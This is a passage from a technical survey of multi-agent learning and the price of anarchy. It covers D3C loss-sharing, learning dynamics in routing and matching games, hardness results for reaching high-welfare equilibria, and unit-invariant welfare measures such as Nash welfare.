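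where $\alpha$ is the size of agent 2's step. This changes agent 1's behavior only if agent 1 can influence that step. In the effort game it cannot, because $\partial f_2/\partial x_2 = 2x_2$ whatever agent 1 does. The predicted loss is $x_1^2$ plus a term that agent 1 cannot change, so agent 1 still lowers its effort. Looking further ahead doesn't help either. An agent that knows the other's effort will fall to zero still does best by making none itself.

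Gemp and colleagues point out that LOLA and two related methods all end at zero effort, which they attribute to the game rather than the learning.

Sharing losses does change the outcome. If each agent keeps a share $s$ of its loss and passes the rest to the other, the slope that agent 1 follows becomes

$$2x_1\left(s - \frac{1-s}{(x_1^2 + 0.1)^2}\right).$$

The agents settle where the bracketed term is zero. When each keeps 90%, they settle at an effort of 0.48 and lose 3.2 each instead of 10. When each keeps half, they reach the optimum. Good mixing weights therefore exist, but D3C agents may or may not find them.

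### What epsilon changes

Whether a low local estimate means high welfare depends on the constant $\epsilon$ in the learning rule. An agent changes its weights to reduce $\text{ReLU}(\frac{d}{dt}f_i^A + \epsilon)$, so when $\epsilon = 0$, it stops changing them as soon as its mixed loss stops growing.

Once the agents' strategies converge, their losses stop changing, so with $\epsilon = 0$ their weights stop changing too. Gemp and colleagues note that agents that converge to a social optimum therefore stay there, but the same argument applies to agents that converge to zero effort.

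A positive $\epsilon$ can keep the weights moving. Suppose that the strategies of two agents have come to rest under their current weights, and agent 1 then passes slightly more of its loss to agent 2. Agent 2 now has a reason to move in the direction that lowers $f_1$. The effect on the growth of agent 1's mixed loss, per unit of weight passed on, is

$$-\,\frac{\partial f_1^A}{\partial x_2}\cdot\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

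If the agents are still mostly selfish, $f_1^A$ is nearly $f_1$, so this is roughly the negative of a square, and passing on more loss would make agent 1's mixed loss start to fall. With $\epsilon = 0$, agent 1 does not respond, because the ReLU is flat for falling losses and programs usually set its slope at zero to zero. With any positive $\epsilon$, agent 1 is on the sloping part of the ReLU and passes on more loss.

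The weights come to rest only when this product is zero for both agents. There are two ways this can happen:

- **$\partial f_1^A/\partial x_2 = 0$.** Agent 2 is at rest, so $f_2^A$ is also flat in $x_2$. The two mixed losses add up to the total, so the total is flat in $x_2$ as well.
- **$\partial f_1/\partial x_2 = 0$.** Agent 2's strategy doesn't affect agent 1's loss. Agent 2 is at rest and bears part of its own loss, so $f_2$ must be flat in $x_2$, and so is the total.

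The same holds for $x_1$, so with a positive $\epsilon$ and no penalty on sharing, two agents can stop changing only where the total loss is flat. With $\epsilon = 0$, they can stop at any equilibrium of the mixed game.

The difference is large in the effort game. Suppose that both agents start at 0.5 and their weights adjust much faster than their efforts.

| Learning rule | Share each keeps | Final effort | Final loss of each |
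|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| D3C with $\epsilon = 0$ | about 89% | just under 0.5 | about 3.1 |
| D3C with $\epsilon > 0$ | 50% | 0.95 | 1.9 |

With $\epsilon = 0$, the agents share just enough to stop the decline, which avoids the worst outcome but leaves the total 64% above the optimum. With a positive $\epsilon$, an agent keeps its weights only while its loss is falling faster than $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ should eventually reach the same result as a large one, because the weights start moving again whenever progress slows.

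The two-player prisoner's dilemma is similar. With $c = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and both players starting at 0.2, the exact rule would leave them at 0.2 or lower, where each loses at least 0.68, compared with 0.5 at the optimum. Gemp and colleagues' players reached the optimum from 1,000 random starting points, which suggests that $\epsilon$ was positive in that experiment. The paper lists its value only for the reinforcement learning games.

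At exactly zero effort, the exact rule leaves the weights unchanged for all values of $\epsilon$, even positive ones. The total loss is flat there because it is at its maximum, and neither agent's effort has a first-order effect on the other's loss. In the reinforcement learning version, a positive $\epsilon$ would still move the weights, but only at random, because the returns are the same in every trial.

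Random movement can be enough if the agents also vary their efforts slightly. Zero effort becomes unstable once each agent keeps less than about 99.01% of its loss. D3C's usual starting share of 99% is just below this threshold, but if the weights stayed there, the agents would settle at an effort of only 0.02.

An agent could recognize the flat point as a maximum if it also knew how the slopes change nearby. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, use such information in a method called altruistic gradient adjustment. Their agents follow

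$$\xi_c + \lambda\,(\xi + H_c\,\xi_c),$$

where $\xi_c$ contains the slopes of the group's loss, $\xi$ contains the slopes of the agents' own losses, and $H_c$ describes how the group's slopes change. With the right sign of $\lambda$, the extra term pushes learners away from unstable points of the group's loss and towards stable ones. At an effort of 0.01 in the effort game, setting $\lambda = -0.01$ roughly triples the push towards more effort.

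The adjustment is still zero when effort is exactly zero. It requires the slopes of the group's loss, so agents can no longer learn from their own mixtures alone. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also argues that the method does not guarantee steady improvement.

### More than one local optimum

Avoiding maxima is not enough if the total loss has several local minima. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that already share all losses equally. Agent 1 plays its first action with probability $p$, and agent 2 plays its first action with probability $q$. Their total loss is

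$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\,p(1-q) \;-\; (1-p)\,q.$$

The total is $-3/4$ if only agent 1 plays its first action, $-1$ if only agent 2 does, and 0 if both or neither do. The best outcome is the lowest total, at $p = 0$ and $q = 1$. But at $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, either agent would raise the total from $-3/4$ to 0 by switching alone, so neither switches.

Which outcome the agents reach depends on where they start. With very small gradient steps, they reach the worse outcome whenever $p$ starts more than $1/7$ above $q$. This is true of 18/49, or about 37%, of uniformly random starting points. Gemp and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 3/7, or about 43%.

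The total falls at every step toward either outcome. With a constant added to make the losses positive, the local price of anarchy is 1 throughout. This game gives no warning, whereas the effort game gives one during its decline.

Adjusting the weights would not help if both agents started with the same loss. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, a follow-up to D3C, that mixing identical losses produces the same loss. At most, mixing rescales each agent's loss, which does not change the equilibria. Gemp and colleagues accordingly describe their algorithm as a search for a "locally socially optimal" equilibrium.

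### When the local and global ratios agree

Under some conditions, local information does lead to good outcomes for the whole game.

**A low ratio at every step.** On a short enough line, the equilibrium is the end of the step, so the local ratio is at least the total loss after the step divided by the total before it. Multiplying these ratios over $T$ steps gives

$$\text{final total} \;\leq\; \text{starting total} \times \rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \dots \times \rho_T.$$

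If the local ratio is 1 at every step, the group ends up no worse than it began. But ratios slightly above 1 can compound. In the effort game, as two selfish agents decline from the optimum towards zero effort, their local ratios are all close to 1 but multiply to 5.26, the game's global price of anarchy. The product of these ratios compares the final outcome only with the starting point, so agents that start badly can keep the ratio at 1 and stay far from the optimum.

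If the total loss is smooth and convex, it is flat only at its minimum. Two agents that use the exact rule with a positive $\epsilon$ can therefore stop only at the optimum, although this does not prove that they stop. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but the effort game does not, because its total loss has a maximum at zero effort.

Gemp and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the price of anarchy is 1 if all agents minimize a group loss with a single local minimum. This needs some assumption about smoothness. Suppose that two agents choose numbers between 0 and 1 and share the loss

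$$3 - x_1 - x_2 + 2\,|x_1 - x_2|.$$

The loss has only one local minimum, which is 1, when both agents choose 1. When both choose 0, the loss is 3, and either agent would increase it by raising its number alone. Both choosing 0 is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 3. D3C's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires slopes to change gradually, and this loss has a kink.

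**A single equilibrium for each mixing matrix.** Kwon and colleagues use this property of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where player 1 always ends up at

$$x_1 = \frac{A_{21}}{A_{11} + A_{21}}$$

when $c = 1$. Gemp and colleagues prove a more general result for games without limits on the strategies. It requires every agent's loss to curve upwards in each strategy variable by more than the combined strength of that variable's interactions with the others. For any fixed weights, gradient descent then leads to one equilibrium from every starting point.

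This removes the dependence on starting points, but the equilibrium can still be bad. Two players who each keep 90% of their loss in the prisoner's dilemma end up at 0.1 and lose 0.82 each, compared with 0.5 at the optimum. The local estimate there is again 1.

**An inequality that covers the whole game.** Tim Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann developed a different condition, also called local smoothness, which *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) applies to models of how people form opinions. It requires that for every two joint choices $z$ and $o$,

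$$\sum_i \Big[f_i(z) + \big\langle \nabla_{z_i} f_i(z),\, o_i - z_i \big\rangle\Big] \;\leq\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(o) + \mu \sum_i f_i(z).$$

The left side uses slopes at $z$ to estimate each agent's loss if it moved alone towards its part of $o$. If $z$ is an equilibrium and agents can move gradually towards $o$, no such move can lower an agent's loss to first order. The left side is then at least the total loss at $z$, so the price of anarchy is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$, as in the original smoothness proof. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) derives a bound of the same form for congestion games in which each user can split its traffic among several routes, and extends it to coarse correlated equilibria.

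Like D3C, this condition uses slopes, but it also compares each point with distant alternatives. In the effort game, let $z$ be zero effort and $o$ the optimum. All the slopes at $z$ are zero, so the inequality becomes $20 \leq 3.8\lambda + 20\mu$, and the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ must be at least 5.26. This lower limit is correct, whereas D3C's estimate at $z$ is 1. But checking the condition requires the agents' losses at joint choices they may never have tried.

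## Where independent learners end up

The price of anarchy describes equilibria, but selfish learners do not always reach one. They may keep changing their strategies, and the group can then do better or worse than at any equilibrium. If they do reach an equilibrium, it may be a poor one even though the game has a good one.

### A cycle that beats the only equilibrium

*Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies a game in which learners do much better than the only equilibrium. Three players sit in a circle, and each shows heads or tails. A player earns nothing if it matches the player on its left. It earns 1 for showing heads against tails and, say, 10 for showing tails against heads.

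At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/11. Heads and tails then both earn a player 10/11 on average, so the three players together earn about 2.7.

Players who learn can instead cycle forever through outcomes that total 11, the most the three can earn. Unless all three show the same side, exactly one matches its left neighbor and earns nothing, while the other two earn 1 and 10. The player earning nothing gains by switching, but then the next player around the circle matches its neighbor and gains by switching too. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of the weight-adjusting algorithms described earlier, approaches this cycle from almost every starting point.

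These learners lose almost no welfare, even though the price of anarchy in this game is about 4 and grows without limit as the prize rises above 10.

### Q-learners on Braess's network

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) discusses a similar gap on a version of Braess's network. On two of the roads, travel time equals the share of drivers who use that road. Two others have a fixed travel time of 1, and the shortcut takes no time. At the equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and a trip takes 2 units of time, compared with 1.5 at the optimum.

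The drivers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each driver keeps a running estimate of how good each route is and usually takes the route with the best estimate, but with a small probability $q$ picks one at random. Carissimo and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which selfish reinforcement learners on this network did significantly better than drivers at the equilibrium.

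Random exploration accounts for part of this. If every driver explores with probability $q$ and otherwise takes the shortcut, the average cost is

$$2 - \tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{2}{9}q^2.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the average travel time falls from 2 to 1.94. If drivers always chose at random, they would average 1.56, only 4% more than the optimum, so on this network drivers as a group do better when they learn badly. Randomness does not help in general, and it makes trips longer in the four-driver network without the shortcut.

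Carissimo and colleagues also add a recommender, a central program that sends each driver a signal before every trip. The signals do not change travel times, but a Q-learner keeps separate estimates for each signal, so the recommender can pick one for which a driver's current estimates favor the route the group needs. The recommender steered even large groups toward the social optimum, and it had more influence when it had more signals to choose from.

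The method doesn't change incentives, but it needs a central party that can predict what every driver will do. Carissimo and colleagues also suspect that it would fail with no-regret learners, which in this game end up at the equilibrium whatever signals they receive.

### Drivers who overreact

Learning can also lead to much worse outcomes than equilibrium. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2020) gives examples. The simplest has two identical roads, and the travel time on each is proportional to the number of drivers using it. An even split is both the only equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

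Suppose that drivers adjust their choices with multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that cuts a road's weight more the more it cost. Let $p$ be the share of drivers on the first road today, $p'$ the share tomorrow, and $s$ the learning rate multiplied by the number of drivers. Then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - s\,(2p-1).$$

Near an even split, a small imbalance changes by a factor of $1 - s/2$ each day. It dies out if $s$ is below 4. If $s$ is above 4, so many drivers leave the busier road that the other road becomes even busier than the first one was, and the next day too many switch back.

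| Learning rate × number of drivers | Long-run share on the busier road | Average cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 86%, switching roads daily | 1.50 |
| 10 | 99%, switching roads daily | 1.97 |

Chotibut and colleagues prove that, as the number of drivers grows, the average cost approaches the worst possible value from almost every starting point. When the equilibrium split is uneven, adding enough traffic makes the traffic pattern chaotic, so it never repeats and tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different patterns later.

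This does not contradict the guarantee for low-regret learners, because these drivers have high regret. In the last row of the table, a driver who follows the algorithm shares the road with almost everyone, while a driver who stayed on one road would share it with half the traffic on average. A lower learning rate would solve the problem without changing incentives. But a rate that works for a small group can be too high for a larger one, since the delays that drivers react to grow with the traffic.

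### Why learners may miss the best equilibrium

Well-tuned learners avoid such swings, but they may still end up at a bad equilibrium when a better one exists. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) ask how many rounds learners need to get close to the best equilibrium. They consider two-player games with $n$ actions per player, the simplest games in which the question makes sense.

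Reaching *some* coarse correlated equilibrium is quick. With multiplicative weights, the number of rounds needed for a given level of regret grows only like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions, so squaring $n$ doubles the number of rounds.

In a two-player game with $n$ actions per player, reaching a nearly optimal coarse correlated equilibrium can take about $n$ rounds. The players choose their probabilities independently in each round, so the record of $T$ rounds is a mixture of $T$ pairs of independent strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues study the problem of finding a mixture that is very close to an equilibrium and whose welfare is very close to the best that any equilibrium mixture of $T$ rounds can achieve. They prove that this is NP-hard if $T$ is at most $n^{0.99}$, or any other fixed power of $n$ below 1, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every game unless P equals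 NP. With $n$ rounds the problem can be solved efficiently, because linear programming finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium and $n$ rounds with suitable weights can reproduce any distribution over joint actions.

The limit applies even if a coordinator knows the whole game and tells both players what to do in each round. It therefore also applies to independent learners, who know less.

### From cliques to games

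The proof uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, where a clique is a group of nodes all linked to one another. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a clique whose size is within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ of the largest, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Anagnostides and colleagues extend a construction by Gilboa and Zemel that turns a network into a game whose good equilibria reveal the network's cliques.

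To test whether a graph has a clique of size $k$, let each player either choose a node or guess which node the other player will choose. If both choose nodes, each earns 1/2 when the nodes are linked or identical, plus a tiny bonus of $b/2$ when they are identical. A player who correctly guesses the other's node wins $k/2$ from that player. In all other cases, both players get zero.

In a single round, a coarse correlated equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. Guessing only transfers reward between the players, so players whose welfare is close to the maximum must almost always choose nodes. Neither can choose any node with a probability much above $1/k$, because the other player would then profit from guessing it. They must therefore spread their choices over at least $k$ nodes, and those nodes must be linked to one another or the players would earn less. The bonus leads both players to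 use the same nodes, which form a clique.

With more rounds, the players can earn the bonus more often. Suppose A, B, C and D form a clique and $k = 4$. In the first round both players choose at random between A and B, and in the second between C and D. They choose the same node half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they spread their choices over all four nodes in a single round. A player who always guessed A would be right only a quarter of the time and would earn $2 \times 1/4 = 1/2$, slightly less than the $1/2 + b/4$ each player gets now.

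Each round now uses only half of the clique. In general, a nearly optimal record of $T$ rounds yields a clique of about $k/T$ nodes, so an algorithm that always found such records would find a clique within a factor of $2T$ of the largest. Finding such a clique is NP-hard for $T$ up to about $n^{0.99}$.

For $k = 4$ and two rounds, the proof uses a bonus below $10^{-8}$ and requires the players' welfare to be within about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ of the best value. No practical learner needs such accuracy, but Anagnostides and colleagues use a modified game to show that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best welfare is also NP-hard.

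A second theorem covers players who tolerate larger errors. If the number of rounds and the permitted errors are constants, and the errors are small enough for that number of rounds, finding a nearly optimal record takes time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, so the exponent grows with $\log n$. When $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$. This theorem assumes the planted clique conjecture, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

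### Whether the assumptions still hold

The conjecture concerns random networks in which each pair of nodes is linked with probability 1/2. In such a network with a million nodes, the largest clique has about 33 nodes. Suppose somebody adds a larger clique by linking all the nodes in a random group. Fast algorithms can find it if it has around $\sqrt{n}$ nodes, where $n$ is the number of nodes in the network, so around 1,000 here. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it if it is much smaller.

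In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) give an algorithm that finds cliques of about $0.33\sqrt{n}$ nodes in roughly the time it takes to multiply two matrices. The best earlier algorithm of comparable speed needed $0.61\sqrt{n}$ nodes. But they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Researchers still treat the planted clique conjecture as plausible. In November 2026, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues based the security of an encryption scheme partly on a form of it in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*.

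Neither theorem uses the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, still stronger than P ≠ NP, remains plausible. The refutation removes one argument that finding cliques is slow in the worst case, but it provides no fast way to find planted cliques.

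### What the theorems mean for learners

The first theorem is not much of an obstacle in small games, since two players with 100 actions each need only about 100 rounds. It matters more when each action is a whole plan, because choosing one of four moves at each of 20 steps gives about $10^{12}$ possible plans. A computer cannot write out all the payoffs of such a game. Anagnostides and colleagues note that maximizing welfare in games described more compactly is typically NP-hard, even without a limit on rounds.

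The problem is hard because the outcome must both have high welfare and be an equilibrium. Without the equilibrium condition, one could search the payoff table for the joint action with the highest total. The theorems therefore do not apply to agents that change their incentives, as D3C agents do, because those agents need not be at an equilibrium of the original game. The theorems are thus no reason to think that D3C cannot find the optimum, though this does not prove that it does.

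### Learning from one's own payoff alone

Independent learners that rely on simple random exploration may settle on the worse of two equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learning tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose actions are safer when agents are unsure what the others will do. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. Hunting hares earns 3 in any case. If a hunter's partner is equally likely to choose either, hunting the stag earns 2 on average, less than the 3 from hares. Noisy learners therefore spend most of their time hunting hares, although both would earn more if they hunted the stag together.

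Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a learning rule that leads to the highest total payoff. Each agent observes only its own actions and its own payoffs, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. The agent remembers one action, the payoff that came with it, and a mood, either content or discontent.

- **Content.** The agent repeats its remembered action, but with a tiny probability $h^c$ it tries another. Here $h$ is a small number, and $c$ is at least the number of agents. If the agent's action and payoff match its memory, it changes nothing. Otherwise it reconsiders.
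- **Discontent.** The agent picks an action at random and then reconsiders.
- **Reconsidering.** The agent remembers its latest action and payoff $u$. It becomes content with probability $h^{1-u}$ and discontent otherwise.

With $h = 0.01$, a reconsidering agent becomes content 63% of the time after a payoff of 0.9, 10% of the time after 0.5, and less than 2% of the time after 0.1. The rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, but the agent also reconsiders after an unexpected improvement.

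Marden and colleagues prove that, as $h$ approaches zero, the share of time the agents spend at the joint action with the highest total payoff approaches 1. The result requires the agents to be interdependent, meaning that at every joint action, any group that leaves out at least one agent can change some outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Two separate road networks treated as one game would violate this condition.

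The proof compares how easily the agents settle at each joint action with how easily they leave it. If one content agent experiments, other agents' payoffs change and they probably become discontent. They then act at random, which disturbs still more agents, and interdependence ensures that this can spread to everyone. The chance of leaving a settled state is therefore roughly $h^c$ wherever the agents have settled. To settle again, they must all become content with the same joint action. The probability of this is roughly proportional to

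$$h^{(1-u_1) + (1-u_2) + \dots + (1-u_n)} = h^{\,n-W},$$

where $W$ is the total payoff. Since $h$ is small, the agents settle far more often at joint actions with a higher total.

These outcomes need not be equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents spend most of their time cooperating, although each could gain by defecting.

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, proposed a related rule that selects equilibria. An agent adopts an experimental action only if it raises the agent's own payoff. Two additional moods, hopeful and watchful, make an agent wait to see whether a payoff change caused by others will last. In almost every interdependent game that has Nash equilibria without randomization, the agents spend most of their time at whichever of these has the highest welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma they defect, because that is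 the only equilibrium. But the ten users in Anshelevich and colleagues' network would share the link that costs 1 most of the time, instead of the link that costs 10. The price of stability, rather than the price of anarchy, then measures the group's remaining loss.

Pradelski and Young show that in a game with no such equilibrium, how often a joint action occurs depends on its total payoff and on the most any agent could gain by deviating from it.

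Garrido-Merchán also discusses impossibility results for uncoupled rules, in which an agent's behavior does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Such rules cannot be guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The two theorems do not contradict these results because they guarantee only that the agents spend a large share of the time at the outcomes described. For any fixed $h$, the agents keep experimenting and occasionally leave even the best outcome.

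### The price in speed, compared with D3C

Marden and colleagues' guarantee holds in games where D3C can get stuck. In the earlier example with two local optima, two agents that share all their losses can settle at a total reward of 3/4 instead of 1, and adjusting their weights does not help.

Suppose each agent instead follows the content–discontent rule, with $c = 2$ and half the total reward as its payoff. The agents spend about 75% of their time at the better outcome with $h = 0.01$, and about 90% with $h = 0.0001$. But the smaller $h$ also makes them much slower to leave a bad outcome. Each stay at either outcome lasts about 5,000 rounds with $h = 0.01$ and about 50 million with $h = 0.0001$.

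Larger groups make this far worse, because $c$ must be at least the number of agents. With ten agents and $h = 0.01$, a content agent experiments about once in $10^{20}$ rounds, so a group that settled on the wrong joint action would in practice never leave it. Starting out discontent does not help much, because all ten agents must choose the right actions and become content in the same round. If each agent has two actions and the best outcome pays everyone 0.6, the chance of this is about one in $10^{11}$. D3C has no comparable proof, but it brought ten players to the optimum in the smooth prisoner's dilemma.

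D3C agents must learn one another's rewards, whereas agents that follow either payoff-based rule need no communication. But the content–discontent rule requires a finite list of actions and payoffs that stay exactly the same when everyone repeats their actions. In games like Coins or Cleanup, the same policies earn different returns from one episode to the next. A content agent would take each difference as a sign that something had changed and keep reconsidering, so the rule would need substantial changes to work there.

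## Whose welfare is counted, and in what units

The price of anarchy depends on choices that the agents' behavior does not determine. Adding a constant to every loss, or measuring one agent's loss in different units, changes the ratio without changing how any agent acts. The ratio also depends on how much weight each agent's loss gets and whether people outside the group count.

### The same drivers, a different ratio

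With the shortcut open, the four drivers take 320 minutes in total when 260 is possible, so the price of anarchy is 1.23. If each driver must first spend 60 minutes on an access road that never gets congested, both totals rise by 240 minutes and the ratio falls to $560/500 = 1.12$. If an employer instead subtracts 60 minutes from each driver's original trip, both totals fall by 240 and the ratio rises to $80/20 = 4$. The drivers take the same routes in all three cases, and selfish routing always adds 60 minutes to their total.

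In general, adding a constant $c$ to the loss of each of $n$ agents turns a ratio of $a/b$ into

$$\frac{a + nc}{b + nc}.$$

As Gemp and colleagues point out, this ratio approaches 1 as $c$ grows and infinity as $c$ falls towards $-b/n$, which is −65 minutes here. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* argues that a measure of inefficiency should ignore such constants. Its example is the time spent on an access road, which no traffic policy can shorten.

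D3C's exact rule ignores constants added to the losses, because it uses only the growth of the losses. The reinforcement learning version is affected by them, because it compares an agent's mixed returns from trials with different weights. If every episode gave each agent an extra 100 reward, this bonus would add 5 more to an agent's mixed return when the agent kept 95% of its reward than when it kept 90%, even if nobody behaved differently. A fixed bonus therefore pushes agents to keep more of their reward, and a fixed penalty pushes them to give more away.

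### Tripling one player's payoff

The ratio also depends on the units in which each player's payoff is measured. Shilov and colleagues describe a game in which multiplying one player's payoff by 3 changes the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. A prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs gives these ratios.

| Choices | Total payoff | Total with player 1's payoff tripled | Product, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
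| Both cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 → 27 |
| Only player 1 defects | 4 + 1 = 5 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 4 → 12 |
| Only player 2 defects | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 → 12 |
| Both defect | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 → 12 |

Both players defect whether or not player 1's payoffs are tripled, because each compares only its own payoffs. But the tripling changes which outcome has the highest total payoff, from mutual cooperation to player 1 defecting while player 2 cooperates.

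Standard utility theory gives no reason to treat either version's units as the correct ones. It infers an agent's utilities from the agent's choices between gambles. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and a coin toss for a pear or nothing, the apple's utility is halfway between those of nothing and the pear. Such choices do not determine the zero point or the size of the unit, so they cannot show whether one agent's unit is worth three of another's. Travel time and money can each be measured in the same unit for every agent, though a minute may still matter more to one driver than to another.

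### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

Shilov and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the agents' payoffs instead of adding them. Tripling one player's payoff triples the product for every outcome, as the last column shows, so the ratio of the best outcome to the equilibrium stays at $9/4$. This measure is called Nash welfare:

$$W(x) = \prod_i g_i(x)^{p_i},$$

where $g_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s gain over a baseline and the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights it is the geometric mean of the gains, and the ratio in the example is then $\sqrt{9/4} = 3/2$.

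The argument for Nash welfare requires a measure to rank an outcome higher if it is better for everyone. Tiny changes in payoffs must not reverse a strict ranking, and the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the payoffs in those outcomes and at the baseline. If the ranking must also stay the same when the zero point or unit of one agent's utility changes, only Nash welfare meets all the requirements. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* shows that if all agents share a unit and only their zero points are arbitrary, a family of measures is allowed, from the sum of gains through their product to the gain of the worst-off agent.

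The remedy requires every agent to gain something in every outcome being compared, since a single zero makes the product zero. It also requires a baseline, and the ratio depends heavily on which one is chosen. For traffic, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* suggests the travel time at which a driver would rather stay home. This baseline at least has a meaning, and one could ask drivers about it. If it is 90 minutes for each of the four drivers, each gains 25 minutes at the optimum and 10 at the equilibrium, so the ratio is 2.5. If it is 120 minutes, the gains are 55 and 40, and the ratio is about 1.4.

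Nash welfare also involves a value judgment about how to compare agents, though it needs no common unit. With equal weights, doubling one agent's gain exactly offsets halving another's, regardless of how much each agent cares about the change.

### Guarantees for the product

Since the usual smoothness parameters also depend on units, Shilov and colleagues replace that inequality with a condition they call multiplicative smoothness. In its simplest form, it requires that for every two joint choices $x$ and $o$,

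$$\prod_i g_i(o_i, x_{-i})^{p_i} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,W(o).$$

The left side combines the gains agents would have if each alone switched to its part of $o$. As in the original smoothness proof, no agent at an equilibrium $x$ would benefit from such a switch, so $W(x)$ is at least $W(o)/\Lambda$. The bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore for agents with vanishing regret, if one computes the product from each agent's average gain.

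Suppose that $n$ agents each choose one resource and the users of a resource split its value equally. If a resource has $k$ users in $x$ and $m$ in $o$, an agent that switches to it while the others stay put gets at least $m/(k+m)$ of what it would get in $o$, so it loses at most a factor of $1 + k/m$. Averaged over all $n$ agents, this factor is at most 2, because the values of $k$ add up to at most $n$. The geometric mean is at most the average, so the condition holds with $\Lambda = 2$. Agents without regret therefore reach at least half of the best possible Nash welfare.

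In the earlier game with ten drones and equal shares, all ten choose the common target and get 1 each. The total payoff would be highest if only one drone chose that target, at 1.81 times the total when all ten do. The geometric mean of the payoffs would be highest if four drones chose it, at about 1.35 times the mean when all ten do.

### Mixing losses needs a common unit

Sharing rewards also treats a unit of payoff as worth the same to every player. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player keeps a share $s$ of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other, cooperation is dominant when $2(1-s) > s$, or $s < 2/3$. With player 1's payoffs tripled, cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by 3 but still raises player 2's by only 2, so player 1 cooperates only if $s < 2/5$. If both players keep 60%, they both cooperate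 in the original game, but in the tripled version player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change the self-interest level.

Mixing logarithms avoids the problem, since tripling a payoff only adds a constant to its logarithm. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each player the logarithm of its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times the logarithms of the others' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium when

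$$\alpha \geq \frac{\log 4 - \log 3}{\log 3 - \log 1} \approx 0.26,$$

in either version of the game. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium for every $\alpha$ up to 1. A player that cooperates against a defector halves its own payoff and doubles the other's, and even a player that weighs both logarithms equally gains nothing by this. Ordinary sharing can remove the bad equilibrium, provided that the units are comparable.

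### When the best total ruins one agent

Even with agreed units, a good total can hide a large sacrifice by some agents. Garrido-Merchán contrasts the sum of the agents' payoffs with the payoff of the worst-off agent. The two measures rank outcomes the same way when all agents receive equal payoffs, so the choice between them matters only when payoffs differ, as they did in Cleanup between the apple eaters and the river cleaners, who received no reward for cleaning.

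Gemp and colleagues give an extreme case, with the losses

$$f_1 = x_1^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = x_2^2 - 1.1\,x_1^2.$$

At the only equilibrium, both numbers are zero and neither agent loses anything. If agent 1 raises its number, agent 2 gains slightly more than agent 1 loses. The total loss therefore keeps falling as $x_1$ grows, and minimizing it would drive agent 1's loss to infinity. D3C agents stopped with losses of 1.079 and −1.162. They reduced the total by only 0.083, and agent 1's loss made all of agent 2's gain possible.

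Gemp and colleagues present this as implicit aversion to inequality, but nothing in the rule measures inequality. Agent 1 stopped because it weighted its own loss about 1.1 times as heavily as agent 2's, which makes its mixed loss flat in $x_1$. With a positive $\epsilon$, the earlier argument implies that the agents could stop only where the total is flat, which here means $x_1 = 0$. An agent 1 that had begun to sacrifice itself would therefore not stop further out.

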